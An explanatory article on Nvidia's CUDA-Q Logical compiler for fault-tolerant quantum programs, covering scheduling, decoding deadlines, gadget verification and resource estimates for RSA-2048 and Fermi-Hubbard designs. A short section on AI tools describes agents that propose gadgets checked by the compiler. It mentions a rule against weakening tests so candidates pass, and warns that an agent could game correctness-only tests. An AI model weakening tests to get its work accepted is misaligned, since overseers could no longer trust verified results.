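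P2 also specifies how to interpret the measurements. A detector is a group of measurement results whose combined parity is known in advance if nothing goes wrong. The simplest detector is a pair of results from measuring the same check in two successive rounds, which should match. A detector error model lists the possible faults, their probabilities, and the detectors and final results that each one flips. A decoder uses this model to infer likely faults from the syndrome. *Composing Detector Error Models* (Kliuchnikov, Lietz and Pastawski, 2026) provides the mathematics for building such a model from separate descriptions of each gadget.

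After P2, the design has a code, gadgets and a way to interpret results. It still has no physical positions, routes or start times.

### P3: physical qubits and a schedule

P3 needs a hardware description that lists the kinds and numbers of physical qubits, the connections between them and the operations the machine can perform directly. The description also includes an "operating point", a set of assumed timings and error rates. For the Pinnacle design by Webster and colleagues, McCaskey's team entered a cycle time of one microsecond, a physical error rate of 0.1% and ten microseconds to decode a bit.

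The compiler assigns each gadget's qubits to physical ones and expands the gadget into preparations, movements, interactions, measurements, resets and waits. This gives a partial order, in which some operations must come before others but none has a start time yet. A scheduler then starts each operation as soon as its inputs and qubits are available. McCaskey and colleagues describe this scheduler as reproducible but don't claim it finds the shortest schedule. With a better schedule, the same hardware might finish the program in less than the P3 running time.

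For the CNOT, the team used an imaginary machine with 290 physical qubits, any two of which can interact. Each of the four measurements takes one round of checks on the enlarged code and one on the original code. In each round, a check interacts with every qubit it covers, and no qubit can take part in two interactions at once. The largest X check in the joint Z measurement covers 12 qubits, so the X checks need at least 12 steps, and the compiler fits them into exactly 12. In a simulation without noise, the resulting circuit gave the correct answer for all four combinations of 0 and 1.

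This exercise tests the compiler and isn't a design for a real CNOT. On a chip with fixed wiring, qubits that are far apart would need extra steps to interact. A fault-tolerant version would also repeat the rounds, because check measurements can be wrong. It would have to order the interactions so that one fault couldn't spread to several data qubits. McCaskey and colleagues list all of this as remaining work for this code.

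A full application may need millions of physical qubits, and describing each one would make the design very large. P3 can therefore treat a patch as one unit with a stated number of physical qubits. It can also schedule one repetition of a loop and calculate the total from that. These shortcuts save computing time but depend on an accurate description of the patch.

The checks at P3 are mostly about physical conflicts. The compiler rejects a design if an operation isn't available on the hardware, if two qubits have no route to each other, or if two operations use the same qubit at once. It also checks that each measurement result keeps its identity, so that the detectors chosen at P2 still refer to the right measurements. None of these checks can show that the assumed error rates and timings are accurate.

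### P4: decoding against a deadline

Some experiments can finish before anyone decodes the results. A researcher testing how well a code stores information can save the measurements and run the decoder afterwards. The corrections in the CNOT can often be decoded later too, because they are only bit flips and phase flips. Control software can track these and apply them to later measurement results without touching the qubits.

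A T gate is harder to handle, because its Clifford correction may have to wait for the decoder. If the target of the CNOT goes straight into a T gate, the decoder must account for the earlier flips and return its result while the program is running, as P4 describes.

A P4 plan assigns each instruction to a controller and each group of measurement results to a decoder. It also sets the queue sizes, the deadline for each answer and the operations that must wait for it. In the example, P3 has already determined when the measurement results become available and which operation depends on them. P4 adds the decoder that receives the results, their path to it and the deadline for the correction. P4 can't change the detectors or replace the decoder that the design specifies.

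The compiler checks that every decoder input comes from a measurement that takes place and that no operation uses a correction before it exists. The hardware determines whether the deadlines are realistic. The research version of P4 has run on a local simulator, where corrections arrive in the right order and affect the rest of the computation. McCaskey and colleagues say this doesn't show how quickly a physical controller would respond or how long a decoder could keep up.

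A separate Nvidia library for the physical link has been public since March 2026. Nvidia's *Introducing cudaq-realtime for programming the Logical QPU* (2026) describes how a control chip next to the quantum processor sends syndromes to a graphics chip, which runs the decoder and returns a correction. The quantum program keeps running and pauses only when it needs the correction.

The round trip took a median of 3.76 microseconds on one graphics card and 8.23 on a larger server system with a more flexible setting. These times include finding and starting a function on the graphics chip, but not decoding. The surface-code designs for breaking RSA-2048 allow ten microseconds for the whole reaction, which would leave about six microseconds for decoding and any other control work on the graphics card and less than two on the server. Nvidia considers the server result experimental and expects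 to improve it.

Quantinuum (2026) announced on 2 December that its Helios quantum computer had also used this kind of link, running a logical computation while an Nvidia graphics chip decoded the errors. Seven decisions during the computation depended on measurement results, which gives 128 possible combinations. One of the codes stored eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones. Helios uses trapped ions, which have slower rounds, so its decoder has more time to respond. The experiment shows that a small machine can carry out the sort of task P4 describes, but it doesn't test whether CUDA-Q Logical can plan one.

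### Builds and provenance

The compiler keeps the results of all these steps in a package called a build. A build contains the original program and the version produced at each level, along with the codes, gadgets, settings and hardware description used. Builds are immutable, so if a researcher changes the code or the scheduler, the compiler creates a new build and leaves the old one unchanged.

The description of the machine is separate from the build, which records how the compiler used the machine for one program. The description covers what the machine can do. If it also included the positions of one program's qubits, compiling another program would change the machine, and comparing the two programs would no longer be fair.

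This record of origins, called provenance, addresses the problem that research groups face when they connect separate tools by hand. Suppose a group compiles one program for two codes, and one version needs twice as many physical qubits. Both versions contain the same P0 program, so the group can compare them level by level to see where they diverge. The cause might be that one code needs larger gadgets or more factories.

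Every estimate also stays attached to its build. A researcher could request a logical count at P0, a projection at P2 and a schedule-based figure at P3 for the same program. The software calculates each one from the program as it stands at that level and doesn't adjust an earlier total. If the P3 figure is higher than the P2 projection, the increase must come from something that became visible between those levels, such as routing or the time factories need to start up.

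The provenance record shows the assumptions behind an estimate, but those assumptions can still be wrong. In the software's library, the main Pinnacle code has a distance of 24, marked "claimed", with a reference to the paper by Webster and colleagues. In the CNOT example, the gadgets' temporary codes have a verified distance, but the complete circuit is recorded as having no certified distance. A reader can see which parts of an estimate rest on someone else's work. If a user enters an overly optimistic error rate, it will appear in the record, but the estimate will still be too optimistic.

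### What an estimate means at each level

An estimate can only include what the compiler has decided so far. A P0 program has no error-correcting code, so it can't support any claim about physical qubits.

| Level | What an estimate can give | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Logical operations, the most logical qubits in use at once, and the demand for magic states | Physical qubits or running time |
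| P1 | Whether the program fits the abstract machine, and pressure on its space, channels and streams | The cost of any particular code |
| P2 | Gadgets and rounds of checks; with assumed error rates and timings, a projected number of qubits and running time | Delays from routing and competition for physical qubits |
| P3 | Running time, qubits in use and bottlenecks in a complete schedule | Whether real hardware matches the assumptions |
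| P4 | Load on controllers and decoders, queues and deadlines | Real response times, unless someone measures them |

One of the team's larger examples is a calculation for a model of electrons on a 16 by 16 grid, compiled for the Pinnacle design. At P0, the program needs up to 513 logical qubits at once, plus one to help perform rotations, so the compute region at P1 has 514 places. The code chosen at P2 stores 16 logical qubits per block, so the program needs 33 blocks. At P3, each block takes 1,620 physical qubits, or 53,460 in all. Equipment for making magic states adds 4,410, and a spare block for attempting rotations adds 1,620, for a machine total of 59,490 physical qubits.

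The estimated running time also depends on the level of detail. An analytical formula, which assumes average resource use for each rotation, gives 225 seconds. The P3 schedule gives 294 seconds. This schedule contains a specific circuit for each rotation and includes the time operations wait for one another or for magic states.

In the team's reconstruction of the 2019 RSA-2048 design, the schedule shows that each factory line takes 379 rounds to deliver its first magic state and 135 rounds for each one after that. A designer who used only the steady rate would miss the initial delay, which hardly matters in a program that runs for hours but could matter in a very short one.

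The P3 figure is more concrete, but not necessarily a better prediction. For the electron model, the formula and the schedule both assume one-microsecond rounds. If real rounds took two microseconds, both estimated running times would be too short, and an error rate above the assumed 0.1% might require a stronger code.

Simulation can test some of these assumptions. Running a P3 build through Stim and a decoder gives a logical error rate with a known statistical uncertainty, but only for the type of noise the user specified. Measurements on real hardware could replace the assumed values, and the software would store them with the build they came from.

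### Who supplies each part

The levels also divide the work among people. Application developers write the program at P0 and don't need to know about codes. Researchers who design codes contribute them at P2, along with gadgets and error models, and can try them on real applications without writing a whole compiler. Hardware makers describe their qubits, connections and timings at P3 and their control systems at P4.

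Some of these contributors have commercial secrets. A company can publish its complete design, distribute a separate component that produces output in the standard form, or run a closed service that returns only results. The compiler can check the output in each case, but not what happens inside a closed service, so outsiders can verify less of an estimate that depends on one.

The work on Diraq's silicon qubits was divided this way, with Iceberg Quantum supplying the fault-tolerant architecture. Nvidia reports that the resulting model provides 1,000 logical qubits with 150,000 physical ones, roughly a tenth of Diraq's previous estimate. Most of that reduction presumably comes from Iceberg's denser codes. The software let the company assess different versions quickly, but Nvidia gives no separate figure for its contribution.

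Application developers currently have fewer options than the paper's abstract suggests. In it, McCaskey and colleagues describe CUDA-Q Logical as interoperable with CUDA-Q and other mainstream programming tools, but they evaluate only CUDA-Q programs and programs written directly for the new layer. They leave adapters for other systems, such as the widely used Qiskit, to future work, so a group with a large library of Qiskit programs would have to convert them first.

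### What was public in September 2026

The first public release covers P0 to P3. Users can write or import a logical program, place it on an abstract machine, choose a code and gadgets, and produce a physical schedule with resource estimates. The release also includes an optional program that reproduces the team's result for RSA-2048.

Several capabilities in the paper were still research code at that point:

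- real-time control at P4
- the test of whether a gadget performs its declared operation
- the construction of detector error models from separate gadgets
- some of the simulators
- the externally supplied code from the CNOT example
- the comparison of one program across several codes

Nvidia plans to add these to supported releases as their interfaces, tests and documentation mature, but the paper gives no dates. Until then, researchers can ask the team for the scripts and settings behind each study.

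Timothy Costa, who runs Nvidia's quantum business, said in the announcement that researchers need a platform capable of "representing all aspects of a fault-tolerant system". The five-level design aims to do this, but the September release doesn't extend to real-time control. Outside groups can use the release to compile their own applications and study the resulting schedules, but they would need more than the release to repeat the CNOT example or most of the paper's other tests.

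## How does the software catch mistakes, and what part does AI play?

Whoever writes a gadget tells the compiler which logical operation it performs and how to interpret its measurements. If either statement is wrong, the compiler could produce a valid schedule and a plausible resource estimate for a program that gives wrong answers. The research version of CUDA-Q Logical can test both statements by working out algebraically what the gadget does when no faults occur, so the tests show whether a gadget is correct but not how well it withstands errors.

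Nvidia's engineers used AI tools to write parts of the software, and they want AI agents to propose new gadgets, which the compiler would then accept or reject.

### Testing the error checks

The detector test confirms that every detector the author declared has a fixed value in a fault-free run, and that none are missing.

The smallest example that McCaskey and colleagues give is one idle round of the three-qubit repetition code. The machine measures whether qubits 1 and 2 agree and whether qubits 2 and 3 agree, and otherwise leaves the qubits alone. Six bits describe the round:

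- two incoming syndrome bits, which follow from the results of earlier gadgets
- two records, which the machine measures during the round
- two outgoing syndrome bits, which the next gadget receives

The machine measures nothing at the boundaries between gadgets. The software works out the incoming and outgoing bits from the records on either side.

Without faults, repeating a check gives the same answer, so the incoming bits, the records and the outgoing bits are three copies of the same pair. That pair can have any of four values, because earlier errors may have left the qubits with any syndrome. Six bits with only two free choices must satisfy 6 − 2 = 4 independent relations:

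| Relation in a fault-free round | Purpose |
|---|---|
| First record = first incoming bit | Detector |
| Second record = second incoming bit | Detector |
| First outgoing bit = first record | Passes the syndrome to the next gadget |
| Second outgoing bit = second record | Passes the syndrome to the next gadget |

The compiler derives the number four from the circuit and compares it with what the author declared. The declared relations must hold for every incoming syndrome and together account for all four. The compiler covers every case at once by treating the unknown bits as symbols, much as a student proves an identity with letters instead of trying numbers.

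A decoder can only use the detectors it receives, so a missing detector can hide an error. For example, a flip of qubit 3 changes only the check on qubits 2 and 3. Without the detector for that check, the flip would not show up in the round.

### Testing the logical operation

To test the operation, the compiler adds a hypothetical reference qubit that the gadget does not act on. It entangles this qubit with the encoded qubit so that their results match when both are measured in the Z basis (0 or 1) or both in the X basis (|0⟩ + |1⟩ or |0⟩ − |1⟩). It then calculates how the gadget changes these two relations.

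An idle round should preserve both relations. A bit flip, or X gate, reverses the Z relation, so Z measurements of the two qubits always give opposite results. A Hadamard gate exchanges the two bases, so an X measurement of the reference matches a Z measurement of the encoded qubit. Each operation produces its own pattern, and the compiler compares the gadget's pattern with the declared operation's.

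Testing with the reference qubit is more thorough than trying the inputs 0 and 1. A phase flip, or Z gate, has no measurable effect on either input, so a test on those two inputs couldn't distinguish it from an idle round. With the reference qubit, it shows up as a reversed X relation.

For larger gadgets, the compiler uses one reference per logical qubit. The code in the previous section's CNOT example stores 20 logical qubits, so the compiler tracks 40 relations, two for each qubit. A gadget that measures one pair of logical qubits must perform that measurement and leave the other 18 unchanged.

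### Deliberate mistakes

McCaskey and colleagues also gave the compiler gadgets with deliberate mistakes, to make sure that it didn't simply accept whatever an author declared. It rejected all of these:

| Deliberate mistake | Why the compiler rejected it |
|---|---|
| Swapping the two records in the repetition code's detectors | Both detectors could change value without a fault |
| Leaving out one detector | The declaration covered only three of the four relations |
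| Declaring the idle round as an X gate | The Z relation had the wrong sign |
| Declaring the idle round as a Hadamard gate | The relation between the X and Z bases was missing |
| Declaring a Z measurement as an X measurement | The gadget didn't measure the declared quantity |
| Using an idle round's detectors for a Hadamard gate | All six detectors could change value without a fault |

The idle round declared as an X gate shows why the compiler needs both tests. Its detectors were correct, so it passed the detector test, and only the test of the logical operation found the mistake.

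The last row uses the Steane code, which stores one logical qubit in seven physical ones. Its three X checks cover the same groups of qubits as its three Z checks, and a Hadamard gate on all seven qubits swaps the two types of check. Each X check after the gate must therefore match the corresponding Z check before it. A designer who copied the detectors from an idle round would compare the wrong pairs. With the correct pairs, the gadget passes, and its declaration accounts for all 12 relations.

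### Joining the error models of single gadgets

Stim can derive a detector error model, the list of possible faults that a decoder uses, from a complete physical circuit. But in many fault-tolerant programs, decoded results determine which gadget comes next, so nobody has the complete circuit in advance. In *Composing Detector Error Models*, Kliuchnikov, Lietz and Pastawski describe how to analyse each type of gadget once and join the stored models as the program runs.

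The difficulty is that most detectors compare results from two gadgets, so a fault in one gadget can flip a detector in the next. Each gadget's model therefore passes on two pieces of information: how the fault changed the recorded syndrome, and what error it left on the data qubits. These can differ, as three faults in the fifth round of the repetition code show:

| Fault in round 5 | Changes the recorded syndrome? | Leaves a data qubit flipped? | Detectors it flips |
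|---|---|---|---|
| The machine misreads the check on qubits 1 and 2 | Yes | No | Rounds 5 and 6 |
| Qubit 1 flips before the checks | Yes | Yes | Round 5 only |
| Qubit 1 flips after the checks | No | Yes | Round 6 only |

The misreading makes the record wrong but leaves the qubits unchanged, so the correct reading in round 6 disagrees with the record. If qubit 1 flips before the checks, both the record and the qubits change, so the reading in round 6 matches the record. The detector in round 6 flips only when either the record or the qubits have changed, but not both.

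To join two gadgets, the software connects the first's outgoing information to the second's incoming information and applies such rules to every fault. Kliuchnikov and colleagues prove that the result matches the error model of the complete circuit for the chosen detectors. The proof requires connected gadgets to use the same code and the same description of its checks.

Different faults may flip the same detectors and results, and a decoder can't tell them apart, so the software merges them into one mechanism. If two such faults have probabilities p₁ and p₂, their shared effect appears when exactly one of them occurs, so the mechanism has probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁).

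### The comparison with Stim

McCaskey and colleagues tested this method on a distance-3 surface code that stores one logical qubit. They analysed three gadgets, which prepare the qubit, perform a round of checks, and read the qubit out. With noise at 0.1%, the gadgets' models list 436, 427 and 9 possible faults, respectively. The team joined copies of these models into experiments of 3, 5 and 10 rounds, with the preparation gadget supplying the first round, and compared each result with the model Stim derives from the complete circuit.

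| Rounds | Detectors | Possible faults before merging | Mechanisms after merging | Same as Stim's model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 1,299 | 219 | Yes |
| 5 | 40 | 2,153 | 443 | Yes |
| 10 | 80 | 4,288 | 1,003 | Yes |

All the mechanisms matched, including their probabilities and the detectors and results they flip. As a control, the team compared the joined three-round model with a four-round circuit, and the two did not match, as expected.

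This agreement is good evidence that joining the models loses nothing, because Stim doesn't use the division into gadgets and comes from outside Nvidia. But both calculations start from the same assumed noise, so their agreement doesn't show that real qubits fail this way. The method doesn't save time yet, because the joining code runs in Python and is slower than Stim. It does let researchers reuse a gadget's model in programs of any length and change the error rates without tracing every fault again.

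Kliuchnikov and colleagues ran a much broader comparison with a separate prototype, covering four families of codes and including storage, Hadamard gates, CNOT gates and the entangling of up to five logical qubits. The results agreed with Stim's in all 1,836 configurations. The largest difference in any probability was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, small enough to be rounding error.

Two-qubit gates are harder because errors can spread between blocks. In a CNOT between two repetition-code blocks, a bit flip in the control block also flips the matching qubit in the target block. The target's outgoing syndrome must therefore combine the incoming syndromes of both blocks. When McCaskey and colleagues deliberately passed on only the target's own syndrome, every mechanism that linked the two blocks disappeared from the joined model. A decoder using that model could not have recognised errors that spread between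 the blocks.

### What a correct gadget can still get wrong

A gadget can pass both tests without being fault-tolerant. A code of distance 8 can correct any three errors, but a badly ordered circuit might let one fault spread to four data qubits. The gadget would still pass because it would perform the right operation in a fault-free run and have a complete set of detectors.

The important measure here is the circuit distance, the smallest number of faults that can change the logical result without flipping any detector. It can be lower than the code distance. McCaskey and colleagues used Stim to search for these undetected combinations of faults in nine surface-code storage circuits with code distances of 3, 5 and 7. The smallest combinations they found had 3, 5 and 7 faults, matching the code distances. The search skips some possibilities to save time, so a smaller combination could exist.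 The team has no such evidence for the surgery circuits of the 100-qubit code in the CNOT example or of the Pinnacle design.

The tests also cover only Clifford operations. The compiler rejects a declared T gate as unsupported, so the software can't yet certify all the gadgets in a useful application. It can still test the Clifford steps that connect a magic state to the data.

Some gadgets pass only the test that checks their logical operation. The surgery gadgets for the 100-qubit code perform their declared operations, but their detectors rely on the block being freshly prepared. In the middle of a program, earlier errors may have left the block with any syndrome, so the compiler can't yet join these gadgets into a larger error model.

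The prototype's error models assume that faults occur independently, so they exclude disturbances that affect several gadgets at once. Neither the gadget tests nor the comparison with Stim used quantum hardware, so they do not show how often a real machine would fail.

### AI tools and the two defects

McCaskey and colleagues say they used AI-assisted tools to design and build CUDA-Q Logical, and that they reviewed and validated the results. In *Composing Detector Error Models*, Kliuchnikov and colleagues say they used AI coding tools extensively for the prototype. They also used a language model to help draft the proofs in one appendix, then checked those proofs themselves. AI wrote first drafts of the introduction, the conclusion and the section on the prototype.

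For future work, McCaskey and colleagues propose a procedure in which an optimiser or AI agent suggests a code, gadget or schedule. The compiler accepts the suggestion only if it passes the relevant tests, so people have to trust the tests but not the agent. If the suggestion fails, the compiler reports why, and the agent can use that information in its next attempt.

The team developed parts of its support for the 100-qubit code this way, under a rule that nobody could weaken a test to let a candidate pass. The tests exposed two defects before the team ran any circuit.

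One mistake was in the description of a gadget that makes 19 joint measurements on the code's 20 logical qubits. The gadget compares neighbouring qubits in a chain (1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on). Its description returned the qubits in the wrong order, so it specified a star instead, in which one qubit takes part in every comparison. The physical procedure was correct, and the team fixed the description.

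For example, if three logical qubits hold 0, 1 and 1, a chain gives a difference in the first comparison and a match in the second, while a star centred on the first qubit gives a difference in both. A program written for the star would handle the chain's second result incorrectly and could apply the wrong correction. None of the paper's example programs uses this gadget, so running them wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

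The other defect was in the verifier, which mishandled the signs of measurements on several qubits. The sign determines whether a result means "agree" or "disagree", so such an error can make a verifier reject a correct gadget or accept a wrong one.

The verifier's defect complicates the rule against weakening tests. When a candidate fails, the test may be at fault, and correcting it can look much like weakening it. Someone has to determine whether the test or the candidate is wrong without relying on the agent that submitted the candidate. The deliberate mistakes help, because a corrected verifier should still reject all of them.

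The two defects are encouraging evidence that the tests find real mistakes, but they aren't enough to judge how productive AI agents are. McCaskey and colleagues don't report how many candidates the agents proposed or how many the compiler rejected, and they don't attribute either defect to a person or an AI tool.

All of this concerns Nvidia's development of the software. Nothing in the company's announcement says that AI did Fermilab's design work.

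### Other AI searches with automatic checks

Other groups already combine AI agents with strict checks. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026), researchers specify what a quantum program must do and limit the resources it may use. A team of AI agents then searches for a program and a proof that it meets both requirements. The agents write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and use Lean's error messages to revise failed attempts.

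The researchers report new reductions in the resources that several algorithms and large scientific simulations need. Previously, people had mostly checked AI-written quantum programs by simulating them on ordinary computers, which limits the size of the programs they can check. A proof can cover programs for thousands of qubits. These are logical programs, like those at P0, so they would still need codes, gadgets and a schedule.

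*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) describes the QEC Challenge, in which people use AI agents to look for new error-correcting codes and software automatically verifies the submissions.

In *OmniQEC*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) use language models to search for qLDPC codes and judge the candidates by how well they suppress logical errors. The search takes into account the code, the decoder and the circuit that measures the checks. Under limits of 98 and 240 physical qubits in total, it found codes that outperformed two well-known ones, one of them the 144-qubit code that stores 12 logical qubits.

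This kind of search measures performance under noise, which Nvidia's gadget tests do not. An agent that only had to pass those tests could propose a gadget that works perfectly without noise but often fails with it. A code that stores information well is also of little use for computing until someone finds gadgets that operate on it correctly. An automated search for complete designs would therefore have to test both whether the gadgets are correct and how well the design performs under noise.

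## Do its estimates agree with published ones?

Even if a design's gadgets are correct and its schedule has no conflicts, the estimate of how many qubits or hours it needs can be wrong. To test these estimates, McCaskey and colleagues compiled two designs for which other researchers had already published figures. One is Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 design for breaking RSA-2048, a task for which Gidney has since reduced the estimate to under a million qubits. The other is a calculation on the Fermi–Hubbard model, which describes electrons on a grid, using the Pinnacle architecture by Webster and colleagues.

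For RSA-2048, the compiled design matches the published calculation to within 0.02% in both qubits and running time. For the electron model, the qubit totals differ by a single code block, but the scheduled running time ranges from 12% shorter to 38% longer than the published formula gives, depending on grid size.

### The Toffoli count for RSA-2048

Nearly all the work in factoring a number N is modular exponentiation, which means raising another number to a very large power and keeping the remainder after division by N. The exponent is a quantum combination of many values. The computer does the exponentiation as a series of multiplications, and each multiplication as a series of additions.

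Gidney and Ekerå reduce the number of additions by handling bits in groups. The machine combines five bits of the exponent and five bits of the number it is multiplying into a ten-bit address in a table of 1,024 precomputed numbers. It then adds the entry at that address to a running total. This "lookup addition" replaces a much longer series of small additions.

The addition is slow because a carry may have to travel from the lowest bit to the highest, as in adding 1 to 9,999. Gidney and Ekerå therefore split the 2,048-bit total into two pieces of 1,024 bits and add to both at once. Each piece gets 38 spare bits to absorb carries, for a length of 1,062. The result is approximate, but the spare bits make it very unlikely that the approximation causes a wrong answer.

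The table breaks down the 5,333 Toffoli gates in one lookup addition and adds the time for each step, from Gidney and Ekerå's timing rules:

| Step | Toffoli gates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the number in the table | 1,023 | 13.8 ms |
| Sweep forward through both pieces to work out the carries | 2 × 1,062 = 2,124 | 10.6 ms |
| Sweep back to complete the sum and clear the carries | 2 × 1,061 = 2,122 | 10.6 ms |
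| Erase the looked-up number | 64 | 0.9 ms |
| Total | 5,333 | 35.9 ms |

The number of lookup additions follows from the same settings. The program takes the exponent's 3,029 bits five at a time, and each group needs two rounds of multiplying and adding. Each round works through 2,088 bits, also five at a time. These are the 2,048 bits of the number, 38 spare bits and one carry bit for each piece. The number of lookup additions is therefore 2 × (3,029/5) × (2,088/5), or 505,965 after rounding up. Multiplying by 5,333 gives 2,698,311,345 Toffoli gates.

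### Running time and qubits for RSA-2048

Gidney and Ekerå published the script behind their estimates, so the Nvidia team could compare unrounded figures:

| | Published script | Compiled schedule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toffoli gates | 2.698296 billion | 2.698311 billion | 0.0006% |
| Time for one run | 5.046158 hours | 5.046228 hours | 0.25 seconds |
| Physical qubits | 19,248,768 | 19,252,128 | 3,360 |

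The Toffoli counts differ because the script uses a smooth formula for the erasing step, where the compiled program has exactly 64 gates.

The 3,360 extra qubits are all in the factories. Each Toffoli gate uses up a magic state called a CCZ state, which each factory line makes in two stages. In the first stage, eight distillation units each turn 15 raw magic states into one better state. The second stage combines those eight states into a CCZ state. The script counts a line as 91 surface-code patches of 1,568 qubits each, or 142,688 qubits. The compiled line also has a physical qubit for each of the 8 × 15 = 120 raw states. With 28 lines, that adds 28 × 120 = 3,360 qubits. McCaskey and colleagues did not adjust either total to remove the difference.

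The five hours are for a single run, and Gidney and Ekerå estimate a 31% risk that a run fails and has to start again. Most of that risk comes from errors that the surface code fails to correct, which they put at roughly 27%. They put the risk from faulty magic states at about 6%, and the approximate additions and the final step on an ordinary computer also contribute. On average the machine needs 1/(1 − 0.31), or about 1.45, attempts, so the expected time is 7.3 hours. Gidney and Ekerå list 7.4 hours and round up to 8 in their title.

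They accepted this risk deliberately. Raising the code distance from 27 to 29 would make errors in the surface code about ten times rarer but would take 15% more qubits. McCaskey and colleagues used the published 31% failure risk rather than calculating their own. They divided the scheduled time for one run by 0.69 to get 7.3 hours.

### Why more than 28 factory lines don't help

Each step of an addition has to wait for the ten-microsecond reaction time, so each piece of the sum can use a new CCZ state every ten microseconds. One factory line delivers a state every 135 microseconds. Supplying one piece therefore takes 13.5 lines, or 14 in practice, and supplying two takes 28.

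With fewer lines, the additions wait for magic states. With more, the states wait for the additions. The Nvidia team compiled the design with 8 to 40 lines and with the sum split into one, two or four pieces:

| Pieces | Bits per piece | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,086 | Levels off at 7.9 hours; 16 lines are enough |
| 2 | 1,062 | Levels off at 5.0 hours with 28 lines |
| 4 | 550 | Falls from 13.0 hours with 8 lines to 4.1 hours with 40, and is still falling |

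With the sum split into two pieces, going from 28 lines to 40 adds about 1.7 million qubits and saves no time. To use the extra lines, a designer has to split the sum further. With four pieces, the 40 lines bring a run down to 4.1 hours, and by the same arithmetic the design could use about 54 lines.

### How the Pinnacle architecture works

The second study uses a very different machine. Webster and colleagues build the Pinnacle architecture from three kinds of module:

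- A processing unit is a row of qLDPC code blocks, with bridges of extra qubits between neighbouring blocks.
- A magic engine makes magic states and feeds them to a processing unit.
- An optional memory stores logical qubits that the program isn't using. The design for the electron model leaves it out.

Of the 1,620 physical qubits in a processing block, the code and its checks take 1,020, four gadgets for measuring logical qubits take 396, and the bridges take 204.

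Software moves a program's Clifford gates to the end and changes the measurements to compensate, so the machine doesn't have to carry those gates out. It performs a long series of joint measurements on the logical qubits, one for each T gate, and each uses up a magic state. One measurement takes a "logical cycle" of 26 rounds of checks, or 26 microseconds at one microsecond per round, so the running time depends almost entirely on the number of T gates.

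The magic engine is designed to keep pace with these cycles. It is a single code block whose logical qubits are split into two halves. While one half distils a new magic state from fifteen noisy ones, the other passes the previous state to the processing unit, and then they swap roles. About one attempt in ten fails a quality check, and the machine discards the state.

At a hardware error rate of 0.1%, the engine in the electron study uses 4,410 physical qubits: 1,020 for the block and its checks, 990 for ten measurement gadgets, 1,650 for fifteen small surface-code patches with their bridges, and 750 for preparing the noisy states.

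### The electron model

In the Fermi–Hubbard model, electrons hop between neighbouring sites of a grid and repel each other when they share a site. Apel and colleagues explain that the model is hard to simulate on ordinary computers because striped and superconducting arrangements of the electrons compete to have the lowest energy. The program in this study estimates this energy to within 0.5%.

Each site can hold one electron of each spin, so a grid of L by L sites needs 2L² logical qubits. For L = 16, that is 512 of the program's 514, and one of the other two reads out the energy.

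The quantum computer simulates the electrons' motion over time and determines the energy from the phase that builds up. It can't apply hopping and repulsion at once, so it alternates between them in many short steps. For L = 16 there are 201 steps, each with 3,072 T gates and 1,024 rotations by other angles. A quantum computer with only Clifford and T gates can't perform most of these rotations exactly, but it can approximate them as closely as the program needs with a series of those gates. Webster and colleagues estimate the number of T gates this takes with a fitted formula, which gives an average of 33.19 per rotation.

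Their running time then follows in three steps:

1. The whole program needs about 7.42 million magic states. Since one attempt in ten fails, making them takes 7.42/0.9, or 8.24 million logical cycles.
2. The rotations need about 410,000 further measurements to check whether they have worked, which brings the total to 8.65 million cycles.
3. At 26 microseconds per cycle, the program takes 225 seconds.

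This time is almost the same for every grid size because two effects cancel. A larger grid needs more work per step, in proportion to L². But the allowed error is 0.5% of the total energy, which also grows with L², so a larger grid can have a larger error and needs fewer steps.

The 225 seconds cover a single run. A real calculation would need several runs, and the number depends on how closely the starting state resembles the lowest-energy state.

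### Qubits and running time for the electron model

For L = 16, the published formula gives 57,870 physical qubits, which Webster and colleagues round to 58,000. The compiled machine has 59,490, because it includes the spare block for attempting rotations, which the formula leaves out. The difference is one block at every grid size, so it adds about 9% for L = 8 but less than 1% for L = 32.

The compiled totals also help resolve an inconsistency in the Pinnacle paper. For hardware with an error rate of 0.01%, the printed formula adds 1,807 qubits for the magic engine, the size used for factoring. That would give 21,243 qubits for L = 16, but the paper's table lists 20,000. The table fits if the engine has 592 qubits, the size the paper gives elsewhere for the electron model. The compiled machine's engine is also that size.

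The running times agree less well. The table shows six of the 14 grid sizes, at an error rate of 0.1%:

| L | Published qubits | Compiled qubits | Time from formula | Time from schedule | Ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19,000 | 20,610 | 224.3 s | 241.7 s | 1.078 |
| 14 | 45,000 | 46,530 | 225.4 s | 199.0 s | 0.883 |
| 16 | 58,000 | 59,490 | 225.0 s | 294.1 s | 1.307 |
| 22 | 103,000 | 104,850 | 225.4 s | 216.4 s | 0.960 |
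| 24 | 123,000 | 124,290 | 225.1 s | 276.8 s | 1.230 |
| 32 | 213,000 | 215,010 | 225.7 s | 310.6 s | 1.376 |

Across all 14 sizes, the ratios range from 0.883 to 1.376. The schedule is shorter than the formula's time only for L = 14 and L = 22, and is about 14% longer on average. At an error rate of 0.01%, the ratios range from 0.934 to 1.346. The ratios don't rise steadily with grid size at either error rate, so a designer couldn't correct the formula by adding a fixed percentage.

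### Where the time goes

McCaskey and colleagues split each ratio into two factors. The first compares the circuits the compiler found for the rotations with the average the formula assumes, and the second covers the time that scheduling adds or saves.

The rotations vary more. The compiler uses repeat-until-success, in which a measurement at the end of each attempt shows whether the rotation worked, and the machine tries again if it didn't. In this study's circuits, one attempt uses 20 to 42 T gates and has a 55% to 100% chance of success. The circuit the compiler finds depends on the exact angle, and a tiny change in the angle can greatly raise or lower the number of T gates the rotation needs.

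The program uses only two different angles, over and over, so the number of T gates each one needs affects the whole running time. An average would work well if there were thousands of different angles. The two angles shift very slightly with the size of the grid, which changes their T-gate counts unpredictably. For L = 14, both needed relatively few T gates, averaging 27.5 per rotation instead of 33.19, which reduced the work by 17%. Scheduling then added 7% to the time, but the program still finished sooner than the formula predicts.

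Scheduling adds time in three ways:

- Two rotations on the same logical qubit have to run one after the other, so a magic state may be ready before any operation can use it.
- Successful magic states arrive every 28.9 microseconds on average, while a logical cycle takes 26. A state that just misses the start of a cycle has to wait for the next one. The formula includes the failed attempts but not this waiting.
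- Each step of the simulation can begin only after the last measurement of the previous step.

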